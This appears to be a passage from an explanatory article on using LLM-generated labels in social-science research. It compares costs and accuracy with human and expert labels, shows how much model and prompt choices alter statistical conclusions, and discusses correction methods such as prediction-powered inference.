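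The large GPT-5.2 set produced better classifiers than the human set for three of the four models, at about a tenth of the cost. The exception was german-bert, which did better with the human labels. The comparison is between budgets as much as between labellers, because nobody bought 24,774 human labels, which would have cost about $2,060 at the rate paid for the human set.

Classifiers trained on human labels made 2.13 false alarms for each hostile comment they missed, almost the same as the 2.15 for those trained on the large GPT-5.2 set. With labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, the ratio was 3.23. All the LLMs flagged far too many comments about border control, though there were few such comments.

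The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels were more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A hybrid pipeline that flags low-confidence labels for checking would therefore flag fewer of the errors made by the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels.

The same GPT-5.2 labels are much less cost-effective for estimating how common hostility is. They matched the human label for 82.6% of the 5,000 comments, and the published shares imply an R² of about 0.30. Adding them to 1,000 human labels would therefore give an estimate about as precise as 1,430 human labels alone. The extra 430 labels would cost $36 from crowdworkers, only $8 more than the $28 for GPT-5.2. The 1,430 figure is rough because the 5,000 comments included extra ones that GPT-5.2 had flagged with an earlier prompt.

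Other training studies disagree about how much label quality matters. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, trained a detector of media bias on more than 48,000 LLM labels, and it did about as well as one trained on human labels, or better. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, the source of the labels made little difference on the simpler task. On the harder one, the best model scored 71.5 when trained on an expert's labels and 66.2 when trained on an LLM's. But every group labelled the same 1,000 sentences, so the study doesn't test whether more cheap labels would have closed the gap.

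### When the model or prompt changes the conclusion

In their main prompt, Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. The model labelled 21.8% of the 25,974 comments as hostile. With a single question about hostility, the same model labelled 30.2% as hostile, though either prompt would look reasonable in a published paper.

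*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. The researchers collected 13 million labels from 18 models for 37 tasks from published social science. They then ran 2,361 comparisons with human labels and repeated them with the labels from each model and prompt. One comparison tested whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The researchers counted a conclusion as wrong if the LLM labels changed whether the difference was statistically significant or reversed its direction.

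Labels from the best models, including GPT-4o, led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and those from the smallest in about 50%. These figures give equal weight to comparisons with and without a real difference. On one task, even some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time.

The 31% is partly due to a strict test. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the LLM labels give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong even if the two estimates are almost equal. Errors were most common near the threshold of 0.05, but they also occurred far from it. The models are now old, and better ones should make fewer errors, but the two GPT-5.2 prompts show that the problem remains.

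Someone who wants a particular result can also search for a model and prompt that produce it. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. In 68.3% of cases where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed it.

Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the model, prompts and tests in advance and reporting every combination tried. They also advise repeating the analysis with several models and prompts. Running five prompts on 10,000 randomly chosen YouTube videos would cost about $270 with Haiku, a small model, and about $6,600 with GPT-4o.

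Different prompts can produce the same wrong label, so human labels are still necessary. Using 100 human labels and no LLM, Baumann and colleagues found a false difference in about 10% of cases. Adding uncorrected LLM labels raised this to between 30% and 40%. Statistical corrections lowered it to around the intended 5%, but many more real differences went undetected. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels led to the fewest wrong conclusions on average, about 20%.

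This seems to conflict with the theory, in which a well-chosen λ never makes the estimate less precise. But the researcher has to estimate λ from the same small sample, and LLM labels add little when they correlate weakly with human ones. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal gain from the weighted method in such a case. A project should estimate R² from a pilot before assuming it will need fewer human labels.

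### Experts make mistakes too

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had LLMs relabel samples from four published datasets, then examined the labels on which the LLMs disagreed with the original. They concluded that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong. This check would have missed any wrong labels that the LLMs agreed with. Two experts independently judged 222 disputed examples and agreed on 75.7% of them, rising to 93.2% after discussion.

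Labels can vary more between individual people than between prompts. On the same 200 TikTok comments, one of Hakimi's crowdworkers labelled 34% as hostile and another labelled 15.5%. An outside expert agreed with the crowdworkers on 96.3% of the comments where they were unanimous, but with their majority on only 71.8% of those where they were divided. A project that relies on one person's labels may therefore be measuring that person's threshold for applying a label.

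Prediction-powered inference can't correct the experts' errors, because it moves the LLM's total towards the experts' labels. If 2% of videos promote the rare myth, an expert who finds all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would report a share of about 3%, and the corrected estimate would also be about 3%.

Reliable expert labels therefore cost more than $2.13 each. If two research assistants judge each of the 1,000 sampled videos, disagree about 10% of them and spend five minutes together on each disagreement, the sample costs about $4,970 instead of $2,130. The higher price of expert labels also makes the LLM labels more valuable. At an R² of 0.33, the LLM labels replace about 490 further expert labels, which would cost $1,040 with one assistant per video and $2,430 with two.
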